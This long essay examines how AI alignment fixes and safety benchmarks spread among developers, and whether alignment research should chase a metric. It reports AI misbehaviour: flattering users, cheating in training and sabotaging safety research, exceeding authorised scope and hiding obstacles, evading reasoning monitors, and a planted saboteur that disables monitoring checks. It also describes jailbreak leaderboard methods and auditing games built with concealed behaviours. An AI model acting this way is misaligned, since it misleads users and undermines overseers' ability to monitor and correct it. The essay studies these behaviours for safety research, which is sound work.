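People like to hear that they are right, so a model that learns from their preferences can learn to flatter them. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2023 that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. They also published tests for sycophancy, but the problem still appeared in ChatGPT.

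On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of it praising plainly bad ideas, and on 28 April the company began restoring the previous version. On 2 May it blamed several changes that had each looked helpful alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

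The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy when deciding whether a model was ready for release, although some of its researchers were already studying related problems.

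OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, let some users try new versions early, and block a launch over behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability even when the measurements looked good. In August 2025 it reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies in less than 6 per cent of a set of test conversations, down from 14.5 per cent.

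OpenAI reversed the update before the company had a release test for sycophancy, so the test can't have caused the reversal. Public tests for sycophancy had existed for about two years without becoming a condition of release. The incident caused the company to act, and the new test helped it keep the problem from coming back unnoticed.

OpenAI had commercial reasons both to fix sycophancy and to keep it. Public ridicule gave the company a reason to act within days, but its own trial had suggested that users preferred the flattering version. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, enough people complained that OpenAI soon restored the older model for paying customers. Many of those who complained missed its warmth, which is different from sycophancy, but a developer would find it hard to distinguish the two from thumbs-up clicks. Sycophancy was a visible failure, as the optimist's reply requires,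 but some users liked it even when they noticed it.

A rollback also doesn't give other companies a fix to adopt, because it only restores one company's older model. By late 2026, sycophancy scores on CheatBench still ranged from 9 to 35 across nine agents, so the industry had no uniform fix.

### Misuse safeguards at the leading companies

The clearest case of a policy causing adoption concerns help with weapons. In early 2025 Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In its tests, the filters cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by about 24 per cent.

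Few customers would pay 24 per cent more for a model that is harder to use for weapons advice, since the people at risk from a biological attack are mostly not the ones choosing the product. Anthropic adopted the classifiers anyway. Its own policy required stronger safeguards once it could no longer rule out that a model would give serious help with chemical or biological weapons, and in May 2025 it said it had reached that point with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent in July because, under its own framework, it was treating that product as highly capable in biology.

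Both companies had test results, but each used its own tests. Their policies set the deadline. The policies don't fully explain adoption, because a company that writes a strict policy for itself probably already cares about the risk, and it can rewrite the policy if compliance becomes too burdensome. Still, the date Anthropic switched on the classifiers is much easier to explain with the policy than without it.

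### Why rivals were still easy to break a year later

Other developers could read about these defences and had more than a year to respond. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how four leading models compared in July 2026. Until then, developers had mostly described their safeguards by comparing a new model with their previous one.

For the tests described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the FAR.AI team collected common techniques for getting round safeguards, mostly from public sources, and randomly combined them into 1,000 attacks. An experienced attacker put together another 500. The team counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The cost in the table is an estimate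 of what an attacker with FAR.AI's software would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The two larger costs are statistical lower limits, because the team found no universal jailbreak whose cost it could measure. In a sample checked by people, the automatic graders missed about 24 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of failed ones, so the true counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher. The team also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more powerful, so a more determined attacker could still jailbreak a model that resisted these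 tests.

FAR.AI published a minimum standard with the leaderboard. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. The standard is deliberately low. FAR.AI says developers can meet it with defences that others have already described publicly and put into production, such as filters on requests and replies and monitors of the model's reasoning or internal signals.

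On its face, this is strong evidence that known fixes spread slowly when customers don't ask for them. About 14 months after Anthropic deployed its classifiers, and a year after OpenAI's layered defences, two of the largest developers still couldn't stop attacks that the leaders could stop. By contrast, the Muon optimizer went from a hobbyists' contest to two large production models in about the same time.

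But like other rankings of whole models, the leaderboard doesn't show which defences a developer has installed. Google and xAI may have had filters that worked badly. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so a rival that began in early 2026 could have adopted the same idea and still done poorly. A defence that is "already in production elsewhere" is clearly possible, but a rival still needs the code, the training data and the people to run it. The delay was probably due to both weak incentives and the engineering work required, and the leaderboard can't show how much each contributed.

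A change between two xAI models suggests that incentives matter. Timm and colleagues also tested the older Grok 4.3. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on that model and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. If xAI could make this improvement in biology, it could probably have made progress in the other areas too. Biological weapons are among the risks that developers' safety policies focus on. The improvement could also be a side effect of some other change to the model.

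Government action may also have led developers to adopt fixes. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government restricted it because of a jailbreak that made it useful for hacking. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic announced the end of the restrictions on 30 June, with the problem fixed, and restored access worldwide the next day. FAR.AI's results date from the week of 13 July, so Fable 5's perfect record in cyber may owe something to a government order that the other three developers had not received. The order can't be the whole explanation, because Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks in the older Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

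### Whether the laggards have changed

xAI seems to have improved a great deal since then. The network-security company F5 publishes its own index of how well models resist attacks, with higher scores for safer models. In July 2026, according to F5 (2026), Grok 4.3 scored 16.25 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08. Grok 4.5 then entered at the bottom of the ranking in August, as F5 (2026) reported. In a later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 was third with 93.31, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.

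If Grok rose from last place to third within a few months, the fixes spread quickly once xAI decided to use them. F5 sells security products and uses its own set of attacks, so its index can't confirm that Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's tests. But in August the index ranked Grok 4.5 last and Fable 5 first, which agrees with FAR.AI's July findings, so its later score deserves some weight.

Nobody outside xAI can say what prompted the change. FAR.AI had sent developers the full report before publication, including details withheld from the public. F5's ranking was embarrassing, and the US government had just shown it would restrict a model over a jailbreak. Any of these might have been enough to prompt the change. The evidence for Google is weaker. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest prompt-injection rate on Gray Swan's tracker, but an agent that ignores instructions hidden in an email may still help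 a user who asks for something dangerous.

FAR.AI directly credits a benchmark in one earlier case. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval measures how often a model tries to talk a user into a belief when asked, including beliefs that would lead to serious harm. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in roughly a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* says that disclosing the benchmark, together with FAR.AI's attacks on GPT-5, led OpenAI and Google to make fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This claim comes from the organisation that built the test, though a developer could easily have contradicted it.

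The improvement lasted at only one of the two companies. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that when FAR.AI tested newer models some months later, GPT and Claude had improved but Gemini had become worse. A private warning about a bad score can get a developer to fix its current model, but to keep the fix in the next model, the developer has to add the test to its own release process, as OpenAI did with sycophancy.

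### Inoculation prompting

Some fixes reach production without a public score. Inoculation prompting, which two groups of researchers described in October 2025, is meant to keep a model from learning unwanted behaviour from flawed training data. For example, some programming exercises reward a model for cheating, and a developer who tries to repair them will miss a few. The developer therefore adds a line to the training prompt that asks for the cheating or says that it is acceptable in this case, then removes the line when the model goes into use.

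The researchers think a model that cheats against its instructions learns to be the kind of model that cheats, and that it learns this less when the instructions permit cheating. That would explain why giving permission helps, even though it sounds likely to make things worse. In one demonstration, they trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters, with an added instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still in capitals. It had tied the Spanish to the instruction and kept the capitals as a general habit.

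In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat in real training environments then began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotaging safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable cut this wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated in those environments. Anthropic said it had already begun using the technique to train Claude.

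Anthropic had measured the technique's effect, but only in its own tests, and the change would not have improved its position on any leaderboard. It also had little commercial reason to announce the change. The technique was easy to adopt because it takes one line of text and doesn't make the model refuse more. Anthropic began using it very soon after publication, but its researchers had helped develop the technique, so they could test it on the company's own models and didn't need to persuade outsiders. The case is good evidence that a developer can adopt a fix quickly on private evidence, but it doesn't show that a second developer would find such evidence persuasive.

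### Fixes found by automated researchers

If good benchmark scores are enough to make developers adopt a fix, the fixes that Chen and colleagues found should spread easily. Their project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic first presented in August 2026, addressed ten problems that public benchmarks already measured: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power-seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty. For each problem, five copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and testing them on a small open-weight model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

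For every benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and a tenth on a third, the ordinary average is 37 per cent but the geometric mean is 29 per cent. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero. This makes it harder to do well by exploiting a single test. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and they kept one benchmark for each problem hidden from the agents.

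The top method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all cases to longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 became a reported result.

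The comparison with people attracted attention but is the weakest part. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had one attempt and couldn't try again after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150. If all 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would put the best one about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. For the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per problem, the figure is 1. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. The costs are more informative, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

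The project's closest test to production used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of Anthropic's alignment training. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for it, and after about 60 hours the model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten problems. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent. The agent used about 2,400 examples, compared with more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. The agent had been optimising for that audit, so the gap between the two versions of Opus 4.8 may be wider in ordinary use.

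Chen and colleagues do not report that Anthropic used any of these methods in a released model, and they list studying production-grade models as future work. The project meets most of the conditions that helped Muon, since the code is published, the methods take little compute, and each result can be attributed to a particular technique. It mainly lacks evidence that the gains survive the long reinforcement learning that production models go through. Muon had the same problem until Moonshot trained a large model with it. After only a few months, it is too soon to conclude that developers have passed the methods over, so the case so far only provides evidence about how fixes are found.

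### The release that OpenAI cancelled

After hundreds of its agents attacked the website Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI built a new evaluation of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, did so in no cases, and OpenAI cited the result in its launch announcement as a reason to delegate work to Astra with more confidence.

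This case fits the optimist's view of how visible failures get fixed. An incident led to a measurement, which became a selling point, all within one summer. OpenAI also says that it trained Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misalignment in Astra as in Sol.

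An outside test was less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two tests used different tasks, so both results can be right, but a buyer who had read only the announcement would have thought the problem was gone.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. These failures may be related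 to the improvement, because an agent that keeps going when a task gets hard has more chances to exceed its authorisation.

OpenAI's cancellation of the model is the best evidence in any of the cases that an alignment measurement can stop a product. The model was meant for ChatGPT and Codex. News of the cancellation came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference, the same day Anthropic launched a competing model. If OpenAI had considered only that week's sales, it would have released the model.

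But the test results were not the only pressure on OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* lists a Senate hearing on rogue agents due the same week, and a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI was also about to apologise to Australia, whose government websites its models had entered without permission, and it had paused training of its most capable models after another agent got round its internet restrictions. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been reckless for legal reasons alone. A bad result at a time without these pressures would better show whether test results alone can affect a release decision.

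OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading a monitor of its written reasoning. After noticing that the models had become easier to jailbreak, OpenAI adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

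On most tests, OpenAI returned to roughly its September level. On honest reporting, one of the two reasons it cancelled GPT-6.1, GPT-6.2 was somewhat worse than the previously released model. GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't tell because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi, a blogger who reviews such documents, is more pessimistic. He argues that unchanged scores indicate a decline, since he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

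OpenAI may also have changed its tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has a section on deception in coding. In the same place, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published nine days after the news of the cancellation, has a section called "Blocker Deception" (a blocker is an obstacle that stops a task), and so does the GPT-6.2 card. OpenAI could have written the test in response to GPT-6.1's failures, or it could have renamed an old one.

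OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company bases its release decisions on much broader evidence than fixed tests. There is no published score that a model must reach, so another developer couldn't adopt OpenAI's standard. OpenAI's public pitch also changed. The announcement for GPT-6 Astra called it the company's most aligned model, while *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* led with better results at a lower price.

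### Separating the number from its companions

The timing of two fixes shows that developers acted when something other than a metric made the problem urgent, even though a metric was available or easy to create. Anthropic and OpenAI built strong safeguards a year before FAR.AI's leaderboard existed, so the leaderboard can't explain why they did. Sycophancy tests had been available to every developer since 2023, but OpenAI added one to its release process only after the public had noticed the problem.

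The numbers still mattered. Without a test for whether a model exceeds its authority, OpenAI might not have known that GPT-6.1 was worse in this respect than its predecessor until customers did. The numbers were most useful as a warning that a new model had lost a fix, as they were for the practitioners Hardy and colleagues interviewed. Preference training is the only clear success in spreading a fix from one company to another, and the number used there directly estimated what customers would buy.

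These cases are also a biased sample, since people remember the fixes that spread and the failures that made the news. A fix that every developer ignored would leave few traces. The times in the table are measured from different starting points, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Fix | Number | Who trusted it | Did the fix help sell the product? | Time to adoption | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
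| Training on human preferences | Raters' win rate | OpenAI and its customers, then rivals | Yes | Six years from the first research to Llama 2-Chat, 18 months from OpenAI's default | Number and demand, hard to separate |
| DPO | Win rate against the older method | Developers of open models | Yes, by making the same training easier | Five months to a popular open model, about a year to Llama 3 | Ease of use |
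| Less sycophancy in ChatGPT | No release test until after the failure | OpenAI | Partly, as some users liked the flattery | Three days to begin the rollback, over three months to GPT-5 | Incident |
| Misuse safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company's own jailbreak tests | The company that ran them | Very little | About four to six months from Anthropic's publication | Company policy |
| Misuse safeguards at xAI and Google | FAR.AI's and F5's rankings | Unclear | Very little | Over a year, with a large gain at xAI since August 2026 | Unclear |
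| Inoculation prompting | Anthropic's internal tests | Anthropic | No | Within weeks of publication, at a company that helped develop it | Internal research |
| Automated researchers' methods | Public benchmarks and an automated audit | The researchers | Unknown | No production use reported | None yet |
| Staying in scope and reporting honestly, GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 | Internal tests | OpenAI | Yes for GPT-6 Astra, less prominent for GPT-6.2 | Seven weeks from cancellation to a partial fix | Bad test results, with incidents and legal pressure |

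## Should alignment research be organised around improving a number?

Researchers were asking for a number to guide safety work well before the current leaderboards. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that machine-learning researchers mostly work on what they can measure, so a good benchmark is one of the best ways to draw them to a safety problem. They also warned against benchmarks on which scores rise whenever models become more capable, a concern Hendrycks later pursued with others in *Safetywashing*. Isabella Duan similarly argued that benchmarks were widespread in machine learning but rare in safety research, and she didn't expect good ones to appear quickly enough unless people made them a priority. One reader strongly agreed with her and asked only how to protect such benchmarks from Goodhart's law. Two years later the same reader admitted to having been diplomatic and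 said they thought it extremely hard to make a benchmark that anyone could trust to generalise far.

AI-Plans tried to turn this difficulty into an exercise at a hackathon on alignment tests. According to its announcement, *Making progress bars for Alignment*, entrants would get ten versions of one model, trained by different methods. Red teams would build models that scored very well on a safety benchmark without having the values the benchmark's designers were looking for.

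### Marks's proposal

In August 2025 Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed a specific number for alignment research to improve. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) contrasts alignment with three fields that already have one. Architecture researchers try to lower perplexity for a given amount of computation, efficiency researchers try to make models run faster, and reinforcement learning researchers try to raise the average reward in standard environments. Alignment researchers have to keep adding qualifications when they explain their goal. For example, resistance to jailbreaks is related but not quite the goal, and curing reward hacking without reducing sycophancy might or might not count as real progress.

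Marks thinks this vagueness causes several problems. New researchers don't know what to work on. Nobody can tell whether interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, deserves more investment than some other approach, so people argue about it. The field defers to a few senior researchers, who have limited time and disagree with one another. Researchers learn how good a project was mainly from its reception after publication, when it is too late to change the project.

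His remedy covers only alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. He suggests that auditing researchers should build tools that help automated auditors succeed more often on a standard set of test models. He considers this success rate the right kind of progress metric, but says researchers would first have to build many more test models and shared software, and then keep updating the tests as AI changed.

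Even a perfect version of this number would measure how well tools find flaws, not how aligned a model is. It could speed up adoption of auditing tools, but it would help alignment fixes only indirectly, for example by letting developers check whether a fix removed a flaw or only hid it.

### How an auditing game tests a tool

In an auditing game, investigators look for a flaw that somebody deliberately trained into a model. The game has four steps.

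1. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and usually also train it not to admit this.
2. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is investigate the model with a given set of tools.
3. The auditors write down what they think the behaviour is.
4. A judge compares their answer with the behaviour that the researchers planted.

In an early auditing game, Anthropic asked four teams of researchers to investigate a model whose hidden objective was to exploit supposed errors in reward models. Its training data included documents describing dozens of these errors, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model even exploited errors that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting. Three of the four teams worked out the hidden objective.

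People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and it is hard to recruit enough experts for reliable statistics. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported using AI agents as auditors instead. It explains that an agent can restart from the same state any number of times, so researchers can test a tool by running the agent many times with and without it. Suppose the agent succeeds in 20 of 100 runs without a tool and in 35 of 100 with it. The tool then raises that agent's success rate on that model by about 15 percentage points, give or take about 6. Because the two sets of runs differ only in whether the agent has the tool, researchers can attribute the improvement to it.

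Under realistic conditions, the agent solved Anthropic's original game in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. The success rate rose to 42 per cent when another agent pooled the findings of many runs. The key tools were interpretability tools and a search tool that finds training examples by meaning. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of reading-group notes on the research, gives 44 per cent as the best rate in the comparison of tools and concludes that the agent seemed to need at least one of those two kinds. The agent did far less well when the interpretability tools drew on data from all three stages of the model's training, which may explain the gap between 44 and 13 per cent.

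According to Boyer, the pooling agent started from ten reports. If each report had an independent 13 per cent chance of containing the answer, at least one would contain it about 75 per cent of the time. The pooling agent therefore probably overlooked correct answers fairly often.

All of these success rates come from a single test model, which the researchers had also used while developing the agent. Marks calls this "obviously a massive no-no", although the team took steps to limit the damage. His first proposed next step is to add more test models.

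### AuditBench's 56 models

Marks estimated that the original test model had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work by one researcher. About 30 per cent of that probably went into a training method that he could now reuse, and he guessed that another model of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3 months. At that rate, 56 such models would take 7 to 14 years of work.

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, used a largely automated process to produce 56 simpler models. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, because the team used two ways of teaching it and two ways of discouraging the model from confessing to it. Half the models learned from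 example conversations and half from invented documents describing the behaviour. The weaker method of discouraging confession trained the model to imitate replies that did not confess, and the stronger method also penalised replies that did.

In a blog post on the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger training reduced confessions from about 51 per cent of test prompts to about 2 per cent in models trained on documents, and from about 9 per cent to about 1 per cent in those trained on conversations.

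The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each test model 16 times using ordinary chat and 16 times with each of 12 additional tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. Several tools rely on unusual prompts. In text completion, the model continues a plain text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. In some versions of these tools, a helper model wrote many varied inputs and gave the auditor all the results.

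| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

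Without a helper, the agent often neglected the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the finding that a tool can reveal good evidence when researchers test it alone and still fail to help an auditor. In one case, an interpretability tool picked out features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. These failures support Marks's choice of measure, since a researcher who checked only a tool's output would overrate it. The failures may become less common with more capable auditors.

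The rankings depended heavily on how the team had trained the test models. On models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. With 224 runs per tool on those models, the difference between two tools has a standard error of about 4 points, so that gain could easily be luck.

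AuditBench's scoring rule would also be easy to exploit. The auditor submits up to ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. Every model in the suite has a planted behaviour, so an auditor can't lose marks for raising a false alarm on a clean model. An auditor that ignored the model and always named the same ten of the 14 behaviours would succeed 71 per cent of the time, well above the best tool's rate. The agent doesn't see the list, but anyone who builds a tool can read it, and Marks had warned that developers who know the answers might unintentionally steer an agent towards them. New test models with secret behaviours would help, as would a penalty for wrong guesses, which Kalai and colleagues propose for factual questions.

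Some researchers have started judging new techniques with these tests. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* evaluates two methods on AuditBench. One looks for a planted behaviour in the changes to a model's parameters, and the other amplifies differences between the model's output and a reference model's. Marks had given comparisons between models as an example of work that needed a clearer test. Anthropic has also released an open-source replication of the original test model, which outsiders lacked when he wrote. In another experiment with the original game, auditing agents without access to the training data found the root cause more effectively when they had a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. The people using the tests in these cases study auditing, so their work doesn't show that developers choose production tools by AuditBench score.

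### Advances that nobody can specify beforehand

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to the aim itself in a comment on Marks's post, calling numbers-go-up science an oxymoron. In his view, great science comes from new concepts that nobody can compare quantitatively with the old ones. For example, it would have been about as hard to predict which open problems in biology Darwin's theory would solve as to come up with the theory. Ngo also thinks alignment is a serious problem partly because machine learning researchers pursue better scores instead of deep explanations of how their systems think. He cautions that asking alignment researchers to do the same would steer them away from what they should contribute.

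Ngo regards the problems Marks lists as normal in a productive science. He thinks junior researchers should be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing, and that a good scientist has to learn to judge research without waiting for other people's approval. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and expects any proxy designed for them to be bad. He argues that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people.

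Marks strongly agrees with Ngo about bad metrics. He replied that he was defending this particular metric after a lot of thought and technical work, not calling for metrics in general, which he would expect to go badly. He thought Ngo's argument applied to any concrete problem, with or without a number, so Ngo needed to explain what was wrong with auditing games. Marks also thinks that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. He gives the example of the atomic physicists of 1945, who produced a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

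Ngo's historical examples are a good reason not to score theories against a fixed list of problems, but Marks wants to score tools. An auditing game could still show the value of a new theory of how models form goals if the theory led to a better tool. Ngo's worry is more persuasive when applied to careers. If jobs and funding depended on the success rate, few people would spend years on a theory that had not yet produced a tool. Koch and Peterson made a similar complaint about record scores and publication in ordinary machine learning. The pressure to have some number will probably grow anyway, because AI agents that do research need something to optimise, as Anthropic's automated researchers did.

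AuditBench has already helped with one of the problems on Marks's list, deciding which approaches deserve more investment, by giving people who disagree a shared result to argue from. In a discussion of *AuditBench* on the forum LessWrong, one reader had expected training against prompting attacks to hurt prompting tools more than interpretability tools. It hurt both about equally, which the reader took as meaningful evidence against a broad style of interpretability for auditing. Another reader agreed but thought the result counted mostly against current methods, since much better ones might exist.

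### Whether small gains add up

Fabien Roger, another Anthropic researcher, doubts that auditing will progress through small improvements. He expects a method to succeed almost always or almost never on a given test model, and its performance to vary enormously from one test model to another. In capability research, by contrast, people combine many tricks that each add at most a couple of per cent to a benchmark, and progress on one benchmark often comes with progress on others. Roger therefore cares much less about a tool that raises an agent's score from 50 to 60 per cent than about one that obviously helps on a model where existing methods fail. He thinks most of the value lies in building good test models, with automated audits as a final check.

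Marks agreed that the test models were the hard part, but said researchers still needed automated auditors because a game they could play only once couldn't serve as a progress metric. He also took the continuous score more seriously than Roger did, though he wasn't sure whether the disagreement mattered.

Results on individual AuditBench models partly fit Roger's expectation. One model, trained on documents, was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, in 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in words, and in 15 with either text completion or prefilling plus a helper. But with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, which is neither almost always nor almost never. User sampling with a helper revealed another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic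 researchers, in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another, and no interpretability tool helped. These examples probably exaggerate how sharply results divide, because Sheshadri and colleagues chose both for the large difference a tool had made, and the first model was one of 12 they had used while developing the tools.

If Roger is right, the average over many models can still rise gradually, but a success rate of 58 per cent would be roughly the share of planted flaws that a tool can find, and progress would mean finding new kinds of flaw. A single average would hide much of that progress. For example, Petri's summaries raised the number of audits that caught undue deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered the number that caught a hidden concern for animals from 60 to 37. The total for the two behaviours barely changed, from 77 to 78 out of 128, though choosing the better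 set-up for each would have given 101. A developer who looked only at the overall average would see that Petri made the agent slightly worse and might discard a tool that finds things ordinary chat misses.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought Marks's proposal was reasonable but worried that the test models would be quite unlike the most dangerous cases. Current models are unreliable at concealing their aims, so an auditor can often catch them by prompting them in many ways and watching what they do. Greenblatt doesn't expect this to work on the systems that worry him most. He also pointed out that a tool might help AI auditors a great deal by making up for their limited abilities, while human auditors could get nearly the same result without the tool by trying harder.

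AuditBench gives some reason to share Greenblatt's main concern. Its three best tools all work through unusual prompting, and their advantage mostly disappeared on the hardest models. Researchers who only tried to raise the average score could end up perfecting the kind of tool that he expects to fail when it matters. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a separate auditing game in which auditors who could only prompt the models could not identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

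The planted behaviours may also be too easy to find because each AuditBench model had extra training aimed at one narrow behaviour, which can leave clear traces in a small part of the model's internal activity. A natural flaw may be more spread out, so a tool that does well on these models may partly be detecting how researchers made them. In other experiments, researchers mostly removed such traces by mixing ordinary text into the extra training data, so better test models are possible.

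Anthropic tested its own release procedure with a more realistic game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, using real records of how its staff use Claude. One saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI systems for misbehaviour, and it stopped the crash by switching off the checks. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the three saboteurs and two harmless models. A researcher who didn't know which was which then identified all five correctly within two hours.

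The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged bad behaviour by the other two in individual transcripts but left this out of its overall report, and their average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models. The person succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This is encouraging evidence about the procedure as a whole, but it comes from one game with one expert auditor, and Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide. The game also shows the danger of reducing an audit to an average, since two saboteurs would have passed.

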